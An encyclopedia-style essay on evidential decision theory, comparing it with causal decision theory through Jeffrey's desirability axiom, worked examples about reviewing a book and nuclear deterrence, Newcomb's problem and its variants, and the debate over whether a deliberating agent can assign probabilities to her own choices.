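# Evidential decision theory and agents that predict their own choices

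## Choosing propositions and choosing acts

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires together bear on what she should do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is one of its two main schools. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965, revised 1983). Its rule is to choose the act with the highest expected desirability conditional on its being performed. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), a defence of the theory, Ahmed restates the rule as advice: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

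Followers of the rival school, causal decision theory (CDT), choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed their beliefs about whatever the act cannot influence. The two rules agree on most everyday choices, because what people learn from their own acts is mostly what those acts will cause. They disagree when an act is also evidence of something already settled, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

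The dispute over rules stems from a difference in what an agent can have beliefs about. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has beliefs about her own acts, just as she has beliefs about the weather. She can ask how likely she is to perform an act and what performing it would be evidence of. An agent in the theory Jeffrey inherited could not ask either question.

### Acts without probabilities

That theory was the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage started from states and outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and is unsure about; an outcome is something she cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes: a rule that assigns to each state what the agent will get if that state is the real one. The value of an act f is then

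U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where P(s) is her credence (degree of belief) in the state s, u is her utility for outcomes, and the sum runs over all states. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives a small example with an umbrella. Rain has a credence of 0.3. Getting wet is worth −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worth −1, and the other two outcomes are worth 0. Taking the umbrella comes to −0.7 and leaving it to −3.

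P assigns probabilities only to states. "I take the umbrella" has no probability in this calculation, because an act is a list of prizes, and a list of prizes is neither true nor false. This separates belief from desire, and it allowed Savage to prove that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

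The drawback of Savage's theorem is that the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including those that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) mentions the constant act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The essay *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* gives a more extreme example, an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Even an agent who is certain that the world contains no such mechanism must rank this act against a picnic.

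### The dominance fallacy

Jeffrey's complaint in the opening chapter of his book was a different one. One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state. If a single P serves for all acts, the dominant act always comes out ahead, and the agent need not even work out the probabilities. Under the heading "Dominance, and a Fallacy", Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to show how this can go wrong. The figures here are Titelbaum's:

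| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

War is worse with nuclear weapons than without them, and so is peace, given the risk of accidents. Disarming is better by 50 in each column, so Savage's formula gives it an expected utility exactly 50 higher for any fixed probability of war.

A believer in deterrence will object that war is not equally likely in the two rows. Suppose she gives war a credence of 0.1 if her country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has one of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Arming is therefore better by 20, even though disarming dominates it.

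Jeffrey argued that the flawed argument is missing a premise. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), he wrote that dominance reasoning is correct if "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament could, for example, defend that premise by conceding that weapons deter deliberate attack but claiming that the added danger of accidental war cancels the benefit. That is a claim about the world, and the table of utilities can't establish it.

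Savage knew of the restriction and asked his readers to frame problems with states that do not depend on the acts. According to Titelbaum, Jeffrey replied that people often reason with dependent states and may sometimes be unable to find independent ones. So he let the probability of a state vary with the act, replacing Savage's P(s) with P(s | a), the probability of s given a. P(s | a) is usually defined as P(s and a) divided by P(a), so the formula now requires the act to have a probability above zero.

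### Everything is a proposition

Jeffrey supplied it by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. In the treatment that Ahmed follows, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a possible world is a complete way things might be. "It rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I get wet" are three overlapping sets of worlds. Every proposition has a probability, and every proposition with a probability above zero also has a desirability, Jeffrey's measure of how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true. In *Decision*, a later chapter that restates the theory, Jeffrey points out that preference applies equally to propositions the agent cannot affect. For example, one can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one.

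A single axiom links the two measures. If A and B are incompatible, and at least one of them has a probability above zero, then

des(A or B) = (P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The desirability of a disjunction is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come true, each weighted by its probability. So "A or B" can never be better than the better of the two, or worse than the worse. It also follows that beliefs affect desirabilities. An agent who likes A and dislikes B will welcome "A or B" more as she comes to think that A is the more likely way for it to be true.

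The value of an act drops out in two steps. Take an act a and any set of states s₁, s₂, … of which exactly one must obtain. The proposition a is the same as "a and s₁, or a and s₂, or …", and these pieces are incompatible. Applying the axiom to them gives

des(a) = Σ P(a and s) des(a and s) / P(a) = Σ P(s | a) des(a and s).

The deterrence calculation used this formula. When the sum runs over single worlds, it becomes des(a) = Σ P(w | a) V(w), where V(w) is the value the agent puts on world w. This is what Jeffrey means when he calls the desirability of an act a conditional expectation of utility.

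The derivation works for any division into states, so des(arm) is the same whether the possibilities are divided into war and peace or into forty kinds of war and three of peace. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and holds that every reasonable theory of choice must have it. Savage's formula lacks this property if it can be applied to any set of states. It gives disarming the higher value when the states are war and peace, but gives arming the higher value under a different division, as a later calculation will show.

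### Why a certainty is no news

Desirability is also called news value, though the name can mislead. Jeffrey set the zero of the scale at the tautology, which is true in every world and so is never news. If the agent is already certain of a proposition A, conditioning on A changes none of her probabilities, so des(A) is the same weighted average over worlds as des(tautology), which is zero. A proposition therefore has positive desirability if its truth would be better than what the agent currently expects, and negative desirability if it would be worse.

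A woman who is certain that she is ruined gives "I am ruined" a desirability of zero on this scale, even though she is not indifferent to her ruin. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, resolves the apparent paradox with an example of two equally probable worlds worth +1 and −1. When the agent learns that she is in the bad world, one can keep the old scale, on which that world is still worth −1, or move the zero so that it is worth 0. Schwarz compares this to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Comparisons between acts are the same on both scales.

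News value also differs from the pleasure of hearing the news. Someone may want her friends to be planning a surprise party, but be sorry to find out that they are. The desirability of the proposition is an average over the worlds in which the party is planned, and in most of those she does not find out. Desirability also does not depend on who makes the proposition true. Titelbaum observes that an agent choosing between a sure dollar and a gamble would do the same calculation if somebody else were choosing for her. Causal theorists later made this independence from agency their main objection to the theory.

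### How much the preferences fix

Like Savage, Jeffrey wanted a theorem leading from preferences to numbers, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved it. The agent now ranks propositions instead of functions. Her ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must obey averaging: if she prefers one museum to another, she must rank "one or the other" between the two. A condition called impartiality provides a test for when two propositions are equally probable. The remaining conditions are structural, and include continuity and the requirement that every proposition can be split into smaller ones without end. If all these conditions hold, there is a probability P and an additive quantity v, which may be negative, such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when v(A)/P(A) is greater than v(B)/P(B). This quotient is the desirability. The agent never has to rank an impossible act, because she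 can leave it out of the algebra.

She loses the guarantee of a unique probability function. According to *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* (Hájek 2004), the preferences fix a single probability function exactly when the desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Otherwise, infinitely many functions fit equally well.

A small construction shows why. Take an agent whose desirabilities all lie between −1 and +1, and define a second pair of measures:

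P*(A) = P(A) (1 + des(A)/2) and des*(A) = des(A) / (1 + des(A)/2).

P* is a probability function, the starred pair obeys the desirability axiom, and des* ranks all propositions in the same order as des. But if the original agent divides her credence evenly between a good half of the possibilities, worth +1, and a bad half, worth −1, her double gives the good half a probability of 3/4 and values the halves at 2/3 and −2. The two agents nevertheless have the same preferences between propositions. The transformation fails when desirabilities have no lower bound, because 1 + des(A)/2 would then be negative for some A, and replacing 1/2 with a smaller positive multiplier would not help. A version with a negative multiplier fails when desirabilities have no upper bound.

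An agent's preferences therefore leave much more open than the zero and unit of her utility scale, which are all that Savage's theorem leaves open. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a result that on an infinite domain like Bolker's, two probability functions that rank all propositions alike by likelihood are identical. Two different functions that fit the agent's preferences must therefore rank at least one pair of propositions differently. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey accepted this consequence and thought that an agent's probabilities cannot be separated from her utilities.

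None of this affects the choice of an act under EDT, since every admissible pair ranks the acts in the same order. But it does mean that a statement such as "she gives herself a 0.3 chance of finishing" adds information to a description of her preferences. Joyce argues that one can get around the problem. An obvious way is to take the agent's judgments of comparative probability as given alongside her preferences.

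### An agent who predicts herself

Such a statement matters in the following case. An editor asks a scholar to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is worth +10 to her. Accepting and never writing it is worth −20, because the editor will wait for her review and nobody else will do the job. Declining is worth 0. Based on her record, she gives herself a 0.3 chance of writing the review if she accepts.

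"I accept" is a disjunction of two incompatible propositions, "I accept and write" and "I accept and never write". Let q be her act credence for accepting, that is, the probability she gives, while still deliberating, to her accepting. The axiom yields

des(accept) = (0.3q × 10 + 0.7q × (−20)) / q = 3 − 14 = −11.

She should decline, because accepting is worthwhile only if her chance of writing is above 2/3. An agent with no beliefs about her own future choices might reason that writing will be the better option once she has accepted, that she will take the better option, and that accepting is therefore worth 10. If her record is a fair guide, she would lose 11 units on average each time she accepted an editor's request on this reasoning.

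The scholar can make it true this afternoon that she accepts, but the writing lies months off and depends on a later self who will have other things to do. She therefore has reason to forecast whether she will write, even though writing seems to be up to her. Jeffrey describes adopting a plan as setting certain conditional probabilities near 1, and he says "near" because the agent may bungle the attempt or revise the decision. The scholar's 0.3 probability of writing allows for the same kinds of failure, which are more likely in her case. If a solemn resolution today would raise that probability to 0.9, then "I accept and resolve" is another proposition within her power. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and she should make it true.

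One of Jeffrey's own examples, on the motto "death before dishonour", also involves an agent who predicts her own choice. She intends to take her own life if dishonoured. She gives dishonour a credence of 0.34, of which 0.33 belongs to worlds where she is also dead, worth 0, and 0.01 to worlds where she lives on dishonoured, worth −100. The desirability of dishonour is then about −2.9, a little below the 0.5 of being dead tomorrow. Jeffrey used the numbers to make a point of logic, that the agent prefers death to dishonour and yet "I am not dead" (6.8) is better news to her than "I am not dishonoured" (5.5). But dishonour is only as bad as −2.9 because she expects to carry out her intention. If she thought she was as likely as not to live on after being dishonoured, its desirability would be −50.

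Evidential and causal decision theorists can agree on all of this. A causal theorist can also predict her later acts, and she will also value accepting the review at −11. Accepting causes the scholar to be in a position to write or to default, and 0.3 is the scholar's credence about how she would behave there. The two theories disagree only when an act is evidence about something it does not cause.

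### The causal formula

To say this precisely, causal theorists need states that the act cannot influence even when its results depend on it. David Lewis called them dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full specification of how outcomes depend causally on the agent's options. Since it already covers what each option would lead to, choosing an option does nothing to make it true or false. The causal expected utility of an act is

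U(a) = Σ P(K) des(a and K),

the agent's unconditional expectation of the act's desirability across these hypotheses. Jeffrey credits the form he likes best to the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

In the deterrence case, suppose the strategist gives 0.7 to the hypothesis that arming would keep the peace and disarming would bring war, 0.1 to war whatever her country does, and 0.2 to peace whatever it does. These figures match her earlier credences of 0.1 in war if her country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. The value of arming is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −10, and the value of disarming is 0.7 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Jeffrey's formula gives the same values, and so does Savage's when the states are dependency hypotheses instead of war and peace. Jeffrey avoids the dominance fallacy by conditioning on the act, and causal theorists avoid it by choosing the states carefully,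 so the fallacy is no argument for EDT over CDT.

A second notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(s | do(a)) is the probability of s on the supposition that something from outside sets the act to a, which cuts the act off from its usual causes and leaves the rest of the causal model alone. If the states are fine enough that a and s together settle everything the agent cares about, then

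- EDT: des(a) = Σ P(s | a) des(a and s)
- CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) des(a and s)

When the act cannot influence s, P(s | do(a)) equals P(s), so the schools differ only in whether they weight the same values in the sum by P(s | a) or by P(s). Schwarz, following Joyce, explains that both measures start from the same values for worlds but weight them using different kinds of supposition. Joyce draws the stronger conclusion that an adequate formulation of causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's theory as its account of what the agent wants.

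The two formulas lead to different choices if the story of the review is changed in one way. In the new version, the scholar has noticed that she says yes to editors in her industrious months and no in her slack ones, and she cannot tell directly which kind of month this is. Saying yes does not make a month industrious. Her overall credence that she would write if she accepted is still 0.3, but conditional on her accepting it is 0.8. The gap between those numbers is the evidential weight of accepting, which is how much supposing that she performs the act changes her beliefs about things the act does not cause. EDT puts accepting at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so the evidentialist accepts. CDT still uses 0.3, which puts accepting at −11, so the causal theorist declines. The causal theorist thinks that accepting in order to have a sign of industry mistakes the purpose of acting. Paul Weirich,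 whom Titelbaum quotes, says that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". The evidentialist can reply that, if the 0.8 is right, most of the scholar's acceptances end in a written review.

The scholar's credence that she will accept, q, affects the causal value of accepting but not the evidential value, provided her conditional credences stay fixed. It cancelled in the evidential calculation, but it remains in the causal one because P(s) is an average of those conditional credences, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to accept or decline. The figures above are consistent if she gives herself a 0.25 chance of accepting and has a credence of about 0.13 that she would have written, conditional on her declining, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.13 is roughly 0.3. If q rises to 0.5 and both conditional credences stay the same, the causal value of accepting rises from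 −11 to −6. At 0.8 it reaches zero. Above that, CDT also favours accepting, so a causal theorist who is already fairly sure that she will accept has a reason to do so.

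## Newcomb's problem

Once the scholar is confident enough that she will accept the review, causal and evidential decision theory agree about what she should do. The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which they disagree no matter what the agent expects to do. As Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem to other philosophers in a 1969 essay and returned to it in 1974 and 1993.

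An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, called one-boxing, or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

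Nozick made the prediction almost certainly right, but not infallible, so both acts remain possible. Later writers usually give a figure for its reliability. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), for example, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli describe a predictor that has been right in 99% of previous cases. Nozick's predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide at random, so the agent cannot avoid the problem by tossing a coin.

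### The two calculations

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out what each theory recommends. Let ε be the predictor's error rate: the chance that someone with a full box takes both, and also the chance that someone with an empty box takes only one. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the box is full. By Bayes' theorem,

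P(full | one box) = 0.5(1 − ε) / (0.5(1 − ε) + 0.5ε) = 1 − ε,

and by the same reasoning P(full | two boxes) = ε. If she values money in proportion to its amount, then

- des(one box) = (1 − ε) × 1,000,000
- des(two boxes) = (1 − ε) × 1,000 + ε × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000

With an error rate of 0.01, one box is worth 990,000 and two are worth 11,000. The evidentialist takes one.

She would do the same with a much worse predictor. One box has the higher value as long as (1 − ε) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000. This holds when ε is less than 0.4995, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Taking one box instead of two only has to raise her credence in the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Everitt and colleagues infer that problems with this structure may be fairly common, since employers predict whether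 their staff will be honest and spouses predict whether their partners will be faithful, and both do better than chance. They add that a predictor might do better still by reading an AI system's source code.

For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's credence that the box is full. Her choice does not influence the contents, so she uses the same p for both acts:

- U(one box) = p × 1,000,000
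- U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

If the probability p that the million is in the box is 0.5, taking one box has an expected value of 500,000 and taking both has an expected value of 501,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal theorist takes both boxes however good the predictor is. (Everitt and colleagues' appendix gives the second figure as 500,500 in one place, but their later tables correct it.)

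This is why predicting her own choice doesn't affect it here, although it could in the case of the review. Suppose she trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time whichever act she performs, and let q be her credence that she will take one box. Then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). If she is nearly certain that she will take both boxes, p is about 0.01, and she values one box at about 10,000 and two at about 11,000. If she became convinced that she was a one-boxer, the values would rise to about 990,000 and 991,000, and she would still have a reason to take both. A causal theorist who correctly predicts her own choice therefore expects to leave with about $11,000 on average. An evidentialist would expect the same for her, but they disagree about whether that forecast gives her a reason to choose differently.

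### The dominance argument

The causal theorist argues that the agent should take both boxes. If the million is in the opaque box, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque box. The contents of the box are already fixed, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both whatever they are.

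This looks like the reasoning that Jeffrey criticised in the argument for disarmament. His restriction, that the probabilities of the states must not vary with the act, rules it out here too, because the box is 99% likely to be full if the agent takes only that box and 1% likely if the agent takes both. Causal theorists reply that the restriction should instead be that the act must not affect which state obtains. On their view, the disarmament argument fails because disarming may bring about a war. Taking both boxes does not cause the box to be empty, so they see no reason to give up dominance here.

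The founders of causal decision theory expressed this in different ways. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper based their theory on what would happen if the agent were to perform each act. If the box is full, it would still be full if she took both. Lewis used dependency hypotheses, and the relevant ones in this problem are "the box is full" and "the box is empty". For Joyce, supposing an act causally leaves the past unchanged. All of them conclude that the agent should take both boxes.

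The argument becomes more vivid if we imagine a friend standing behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one. Whatever he sees, he will hope that the agent takes both. She can work this out without asking him, so it seems perverse for her to take only the opaque box. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that CDT's greatest appeal is the thought that it would be bizarre to choose an act for anything other than its effects.

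An evidentialist can agree with everything the friend thinks. If she could see into the box, her act would no longer be evidence about its contents and she too would take both, which is why she would rather not look. Because she can't see into it, taking one box is still a strong sign to her, though not to the friend, that the million is there. She denies that she should act now as she would if she knew more, when what she would learn is connected with the act itself.

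### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

Evidentialists have their own argument, usually called "Why ain'cha rich?", which Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price have defended. On average, people who take one box end up with far more money than people who take two, and everyone can see this before choosing. A theory that recommends two-boxing therefore recommends the option that foreseeably does worse. Everitt and colleagues also favor one-boxing, because they hold that a decision procedure should be judged by how much utility the agent ends up with.

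Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer on average. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarises their usual reply, which is that the predictor has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions. If an eccentric secretly paid a million dollars to everyone he took for a believer in astrology, believers would be richer than sceptics, but this wouldn't be an argument for astrology.

As an argument for two-boxing, the reply is circular. One-boxing is irrational only if the dominance argument is sound, and the evidentialist rejects that argument. The comparison with astrology is also imperfect. The eccentric pays people for a belief, and they can do nothing at the moment of payment to qualify. The predictor uses people's beliefs and theories only as evidence of what they will do. Someone who takes one box out of habit or superstition is as likely to find the million as someone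 who does so because of Jeffrey's theory. The evidentialist says that an agent only has to take one box to belong to the group that is nearly always rich.

The causal theorist will object to "only has to", because taking one box shows that an agent was already in the group for whom the predictor filled the box, but does not put her there. The causal theorist can admit that she would like to have been a one-boxer when the predictor studied her, and that with enough warning she might pay to bind herself to one-boxing. How much warning she needs depends on the method of prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that if the predictor relies on a sample of her DNA taken at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from any later point of view. The causal theorist's reply therefore explains how a rational agent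 could foreseeably end up poor, but she still needs the dominance argument to show that two-boxers are rational.

### Two comparisons

The two sides also disagree about whose winnings to compare. Suppose 1,000 people face the boxes, half take one box and half take both, and the predictor is wrong for 1% of each half.

| | Full box | Empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 495 people with $1,000,000 | 5 people with $0 | $990,000 |
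| Two-boxers | 5 people with $1,001,000 | 495 people with $1,000 | $11,000 |

The causal theorist compares people whose boxes had the same contents. Two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. One-boxers have the higher average only because they got nearly all the full boxes. A person with an empty box could not have won more than $1,000, and the causal theorist thinks it unfair to hold that against her choice, because a test of who chooses well should give everyone the same opportunities.

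The evidentialist compares all 1,000 people who faced the same predictor. None of them knew which column of the table they were in, so they all had the same information and the same two options. Those who took one box got $979,000 more on average than those who took both. For the evidentialist, comparing people within a column relies on a fact that none of them could use when choosing.

MacDermott and colleagues describe how one might estimate the probabilities that each theory needs. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the problem and record their choices and payoffs. For CDT, one would have to run a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns people to take one box or two, and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. Full boxes would then be equally common in both groups, so the two-boxers would come out $1,000 ahead on average.

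In medicine, a randomised trial is usually a better guide than observational data. If doctors give a strong drug mostly to their sickest patients, the patients who take it may die more often even though it helps them. An evidentialist doctor can accept this, because once she has read a patient's chart, her decision to prescribe the drug gives her no new evidence about how sick he is. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is still evidence about the box even if she has considered every argument for two-boxing and been convinced, since a good predictor will have foreseen that too. She cannot decide to make her choice independent of the prediction, as random assignment would. The causal theorist answers that she wants to know what her act would bring about, and a randomised trial measures that even if she can never take part in one.

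A variant with two transparent boxes is awkward for the evidentialist. The predictor now fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when she sees the million in it. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, the agent can already see the contents, so her act gives her no further evidence about them, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Evidentialists will therefore usually find the second box empty, while people who would have left the thousand dollars behind will usually get the million. If asked why she isn't rich, the evidentialist can naturally answer that a fair comparison is between people with the same evidence, and among people who see a full box, those who take both do better. In the original problem everyone has the same evidence, so this standard still favours one-boxing.

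The answer is consistent, but it weakens the argument from average returns. Like the causal theorist, the evidentialist now refuses to count the winnings of people who were in a different position when they chose. She holds fixed what the agent knows, while the causal theorist holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. Someone who wants to count every winner needs another theory, such as functional decision theory, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss. Under this theory, an agent chooses the way she would like every instance of her decision procedure to behave, so she takes one box in both versions.

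### The agent as a simulation

A causal theorist may still have a reason to take one box, depending on how the predictor works. An obvious way to predict someone's choice is to simulate her in detail and see what the simulation does. The simulated agent would see two boxes and seem to remember the same life as the real one, so an agent facing the boxes can't rule out that she is the simulation. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal proposed versions of this argument in the mid-2000s, and Cooper and colleagues develop it formally.

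If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or to leave it empty, so taking one box brings about a gain of $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. With a credence of 0.5 in each possibility, Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing is better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

A much smaller credence would also be enough. If s is her credence that she is the simulation, one-boxing is better whenever 1,000,000s is greater than 1,000(1 − s), or when s is above 1/1,001. She is still following CDT, but the dominance argument no longer applies to her, because as far as she knows the contents of the box may depend causally on what she does.

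This works only if the predictor's method involves something that she might be, such as a simulation of her. A predictor that relied on her school reports would not qualify. Cooper and colleagues consider the reply that she should identify with the prediction anyway, because it matches her behaviour exactly. But a note that reads "one box" may also match what she does, and it is hard to believe that she might be the note. The simulated agent must also want the real one to be rich. If she wanted money only for herself, she would have no reason to leave the thousand dollars in order to fill a box in the outside world.

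With a less reliable predictor, how she divides her credence between being real and being simulated also matters. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. Heads therefore produces one agent and tails produces two, which makes the case resemble the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory in between. "Halfers" keep a credence of 1/2 in tails and divide it between the two agents, which gives the agent in Newcomb's problem a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each outcome by the number of agents in it, which gives her a 1/3 chance.

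If the transparent box holds $1,000, either answer is enough for one-boxing. If it holds $400,000, the evidentialist still takes one box, because the expected payoff is $750,000 for one box (0.75 × $1,000,000) and $650,000 for both ($400,000 + 0.25 × $1,000,000). A causal theorist who is a thirder also takes one box, because a third of $1,000,000 is more than two thirds of $400,000. A causal theorist who is a halfer takes both, because a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three quarters of $400,000. The simulation argument therefore makes CDT agree with EDT in this case only if thirders are right, which philosophers also dispute.

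Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs of this kind let a causal theorist follow whatever policy an evidentialist would have chosen in advance. One condition is that the predictor's behaviour must vary continuously with the agent's probability of taking one box. Nozick's rule about random choices, read strictly, violates this condition, because the box is full if the agent is certain to take one box but empty if the agent leaves any part of the decision to chance.

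### How people answer

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported, in a passage quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that they "seem to divide almost evenly". Nozick himself preferred to take both boxes, according to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb’s Problem*, whereas Newcomb preferred to take one. When Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, the letters he received favoured one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate. Isaac Asimov sided with the minority and chose both boxes to assert his free will against the predictor.

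Professional philosophers, by contrast, lean towards taking two boxes. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists the answers of the 1,785 respondents to the latest PhilPapers Survey, which ran in October and November 2020. On Newcomb's problem, 714 of them skipped the question or said that they did not know it well enough. Of the remaining 1,071, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and about 31% gave some other answer. In the 2009 survey, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one, but that survey drew on a narrower group of departments and counted people who skipped the question among the "other" answers. The rise in both figures is therefore not evidence that opinion changed.

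Specialists are less evenly divided. Among the 48 respondents in 2020 who worked on decision theory, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Perhaps specialists understand the arguments better, or perhaps people drawn to causal reasoning are more likely to enter a field where most of their teachers are two-boxers. The survey results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In his 1993 book, *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick suggested that most people find both kinds of reasoning persuasive, and that the amounts of money affect which one they follow. He proposed giving each kind of expected utility a weight and choosing the act with the highest weighted total. With the usual amounts and an error rate of 0.01, one-boxing is better by 979,000 on the evidential calculation and worse by 1,000 on the causal one. If the two weights sum to 1, an agent will take one box when the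 evidential weight is above 1/980. If the transparent box holds $900,000 instead, the evidential advantage falls to 80,000 and the causal disadvantage rises to 900,000, so the evidential weight must be above about 0.92.

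## Bets on one's own choice

In the story of the review, the causal value of accepting rose and fell with q, the scholar's credence that she would accept. Some philosophers deny that she can have such a credence while she is still making up her mind. They think she can estimate how likely she is to write the review next spring, or how a colleague would answer the same editor, but no longer has a probability for her own answer once she begins to deliberate about it. Isaac Levi summarized this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had argued for it in 1977, and thought it absurd to assign probabilities to things that one can bring about at will.

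Jeffrey assigned probabilities to an agent's own acts, since in his theory an act is a proposition like any other. Whether he was justified in doing so depends largely on what happens when someone offers a deliberating agent a bet on her own choice.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Rabinowicz counts Jeffrey among those who hold some version of the weak thesis. Jeffrey's formula requires every act to have a probability above zero, so his theory fits the weak thesis but contradicts the strong one.

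Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that this weak thesis is too strong to be true. A diner choosing between red and white wine can be certain that she will order one or the other, so she already gives probability 1 to a prediction about her choice. Levi admits that this is a quibble, but his point about probability 0 is more serious. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads has probability 1 of settling at one half. It has probability 0 of not doing so, but this is still possible. An option could likewise have probability 0 and still be what Levi calls a serious possibility, which is something compatible with everything the agent fully believes. His own weak thesis requires only that each option be a serious possibility for her. He keeps the strong thesis almost unchanged. In his version, the agent gives probability 1 to her choosing one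 of the options and 0 to her choosing none, but gives no probability to any claim about which option she will choose.

Neither thesis applies to choices the agent will make later, and this has an odd result. In the afternoon, the diner may think she is 70% likely to order red that evening, based on what she usually orders. When she opens the menu at seven o'clock, she still remembers the same evidence but is supposed to have no credence about what she will order. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the strong thesis could say that the estimate is still in her mind but that the part of her that chooses cannot access it.

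### What a bet can measure

The argument for the strong thesis starts from a traditional way of measuring credences, which equates an agent's credence in a proposition with her betting rate on it. A bet on a proposition has a price C and pays a stake S if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for an agent if she is equally willing to buy it and to sell it, and her betting rate is then C/S. If her fair price for a bet that pays 200 is 90, her betting rate is 0.45, and so, on this view, is her credence.

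Spohn considered a bet on an act that the agent is deciding whether to perform. Suppose white wine is worth 4 units more to a diner than red, and someone offers her a bet that she will order red. The bet costs 10 and pays 15. If she buys it and orders red, she gains 5, more than the 4 she loses by not having white, so she should do both. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of price to payout is the same, but she would gain only 2, so she should decline the bet and order white.

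The diner's willingness to bet depends on the net gain, S − C, and not on the betting odds. A bet that costs 100 and pays 105 would normally attract only someone who was more than 95% sure of winning, but she should take it, because a net gain of 5 is enough to change her order. She should refuse a bet that costs 1 and pays 4, although its odds look generous, because a net gain of 3 is not enough. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for ordering red, and therefore no credence that she will.

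As Rabinowicz points out, this assumes that the diner is certain to order red if she takes the bet. If she had any doubt, she might well refuse to risk 100 to gain 5. Having control over the choice would not remove the doubt, because she can be sure that she would get red if she decided on it and still be unsure whether she would decide on it after placing the bet. Only certainty that she will act rationally would remove it. But if she has that certainty and can work out which option is rational, she is also certain that she will not take the others. This violates the weak thesis, so Spohn would be defending the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

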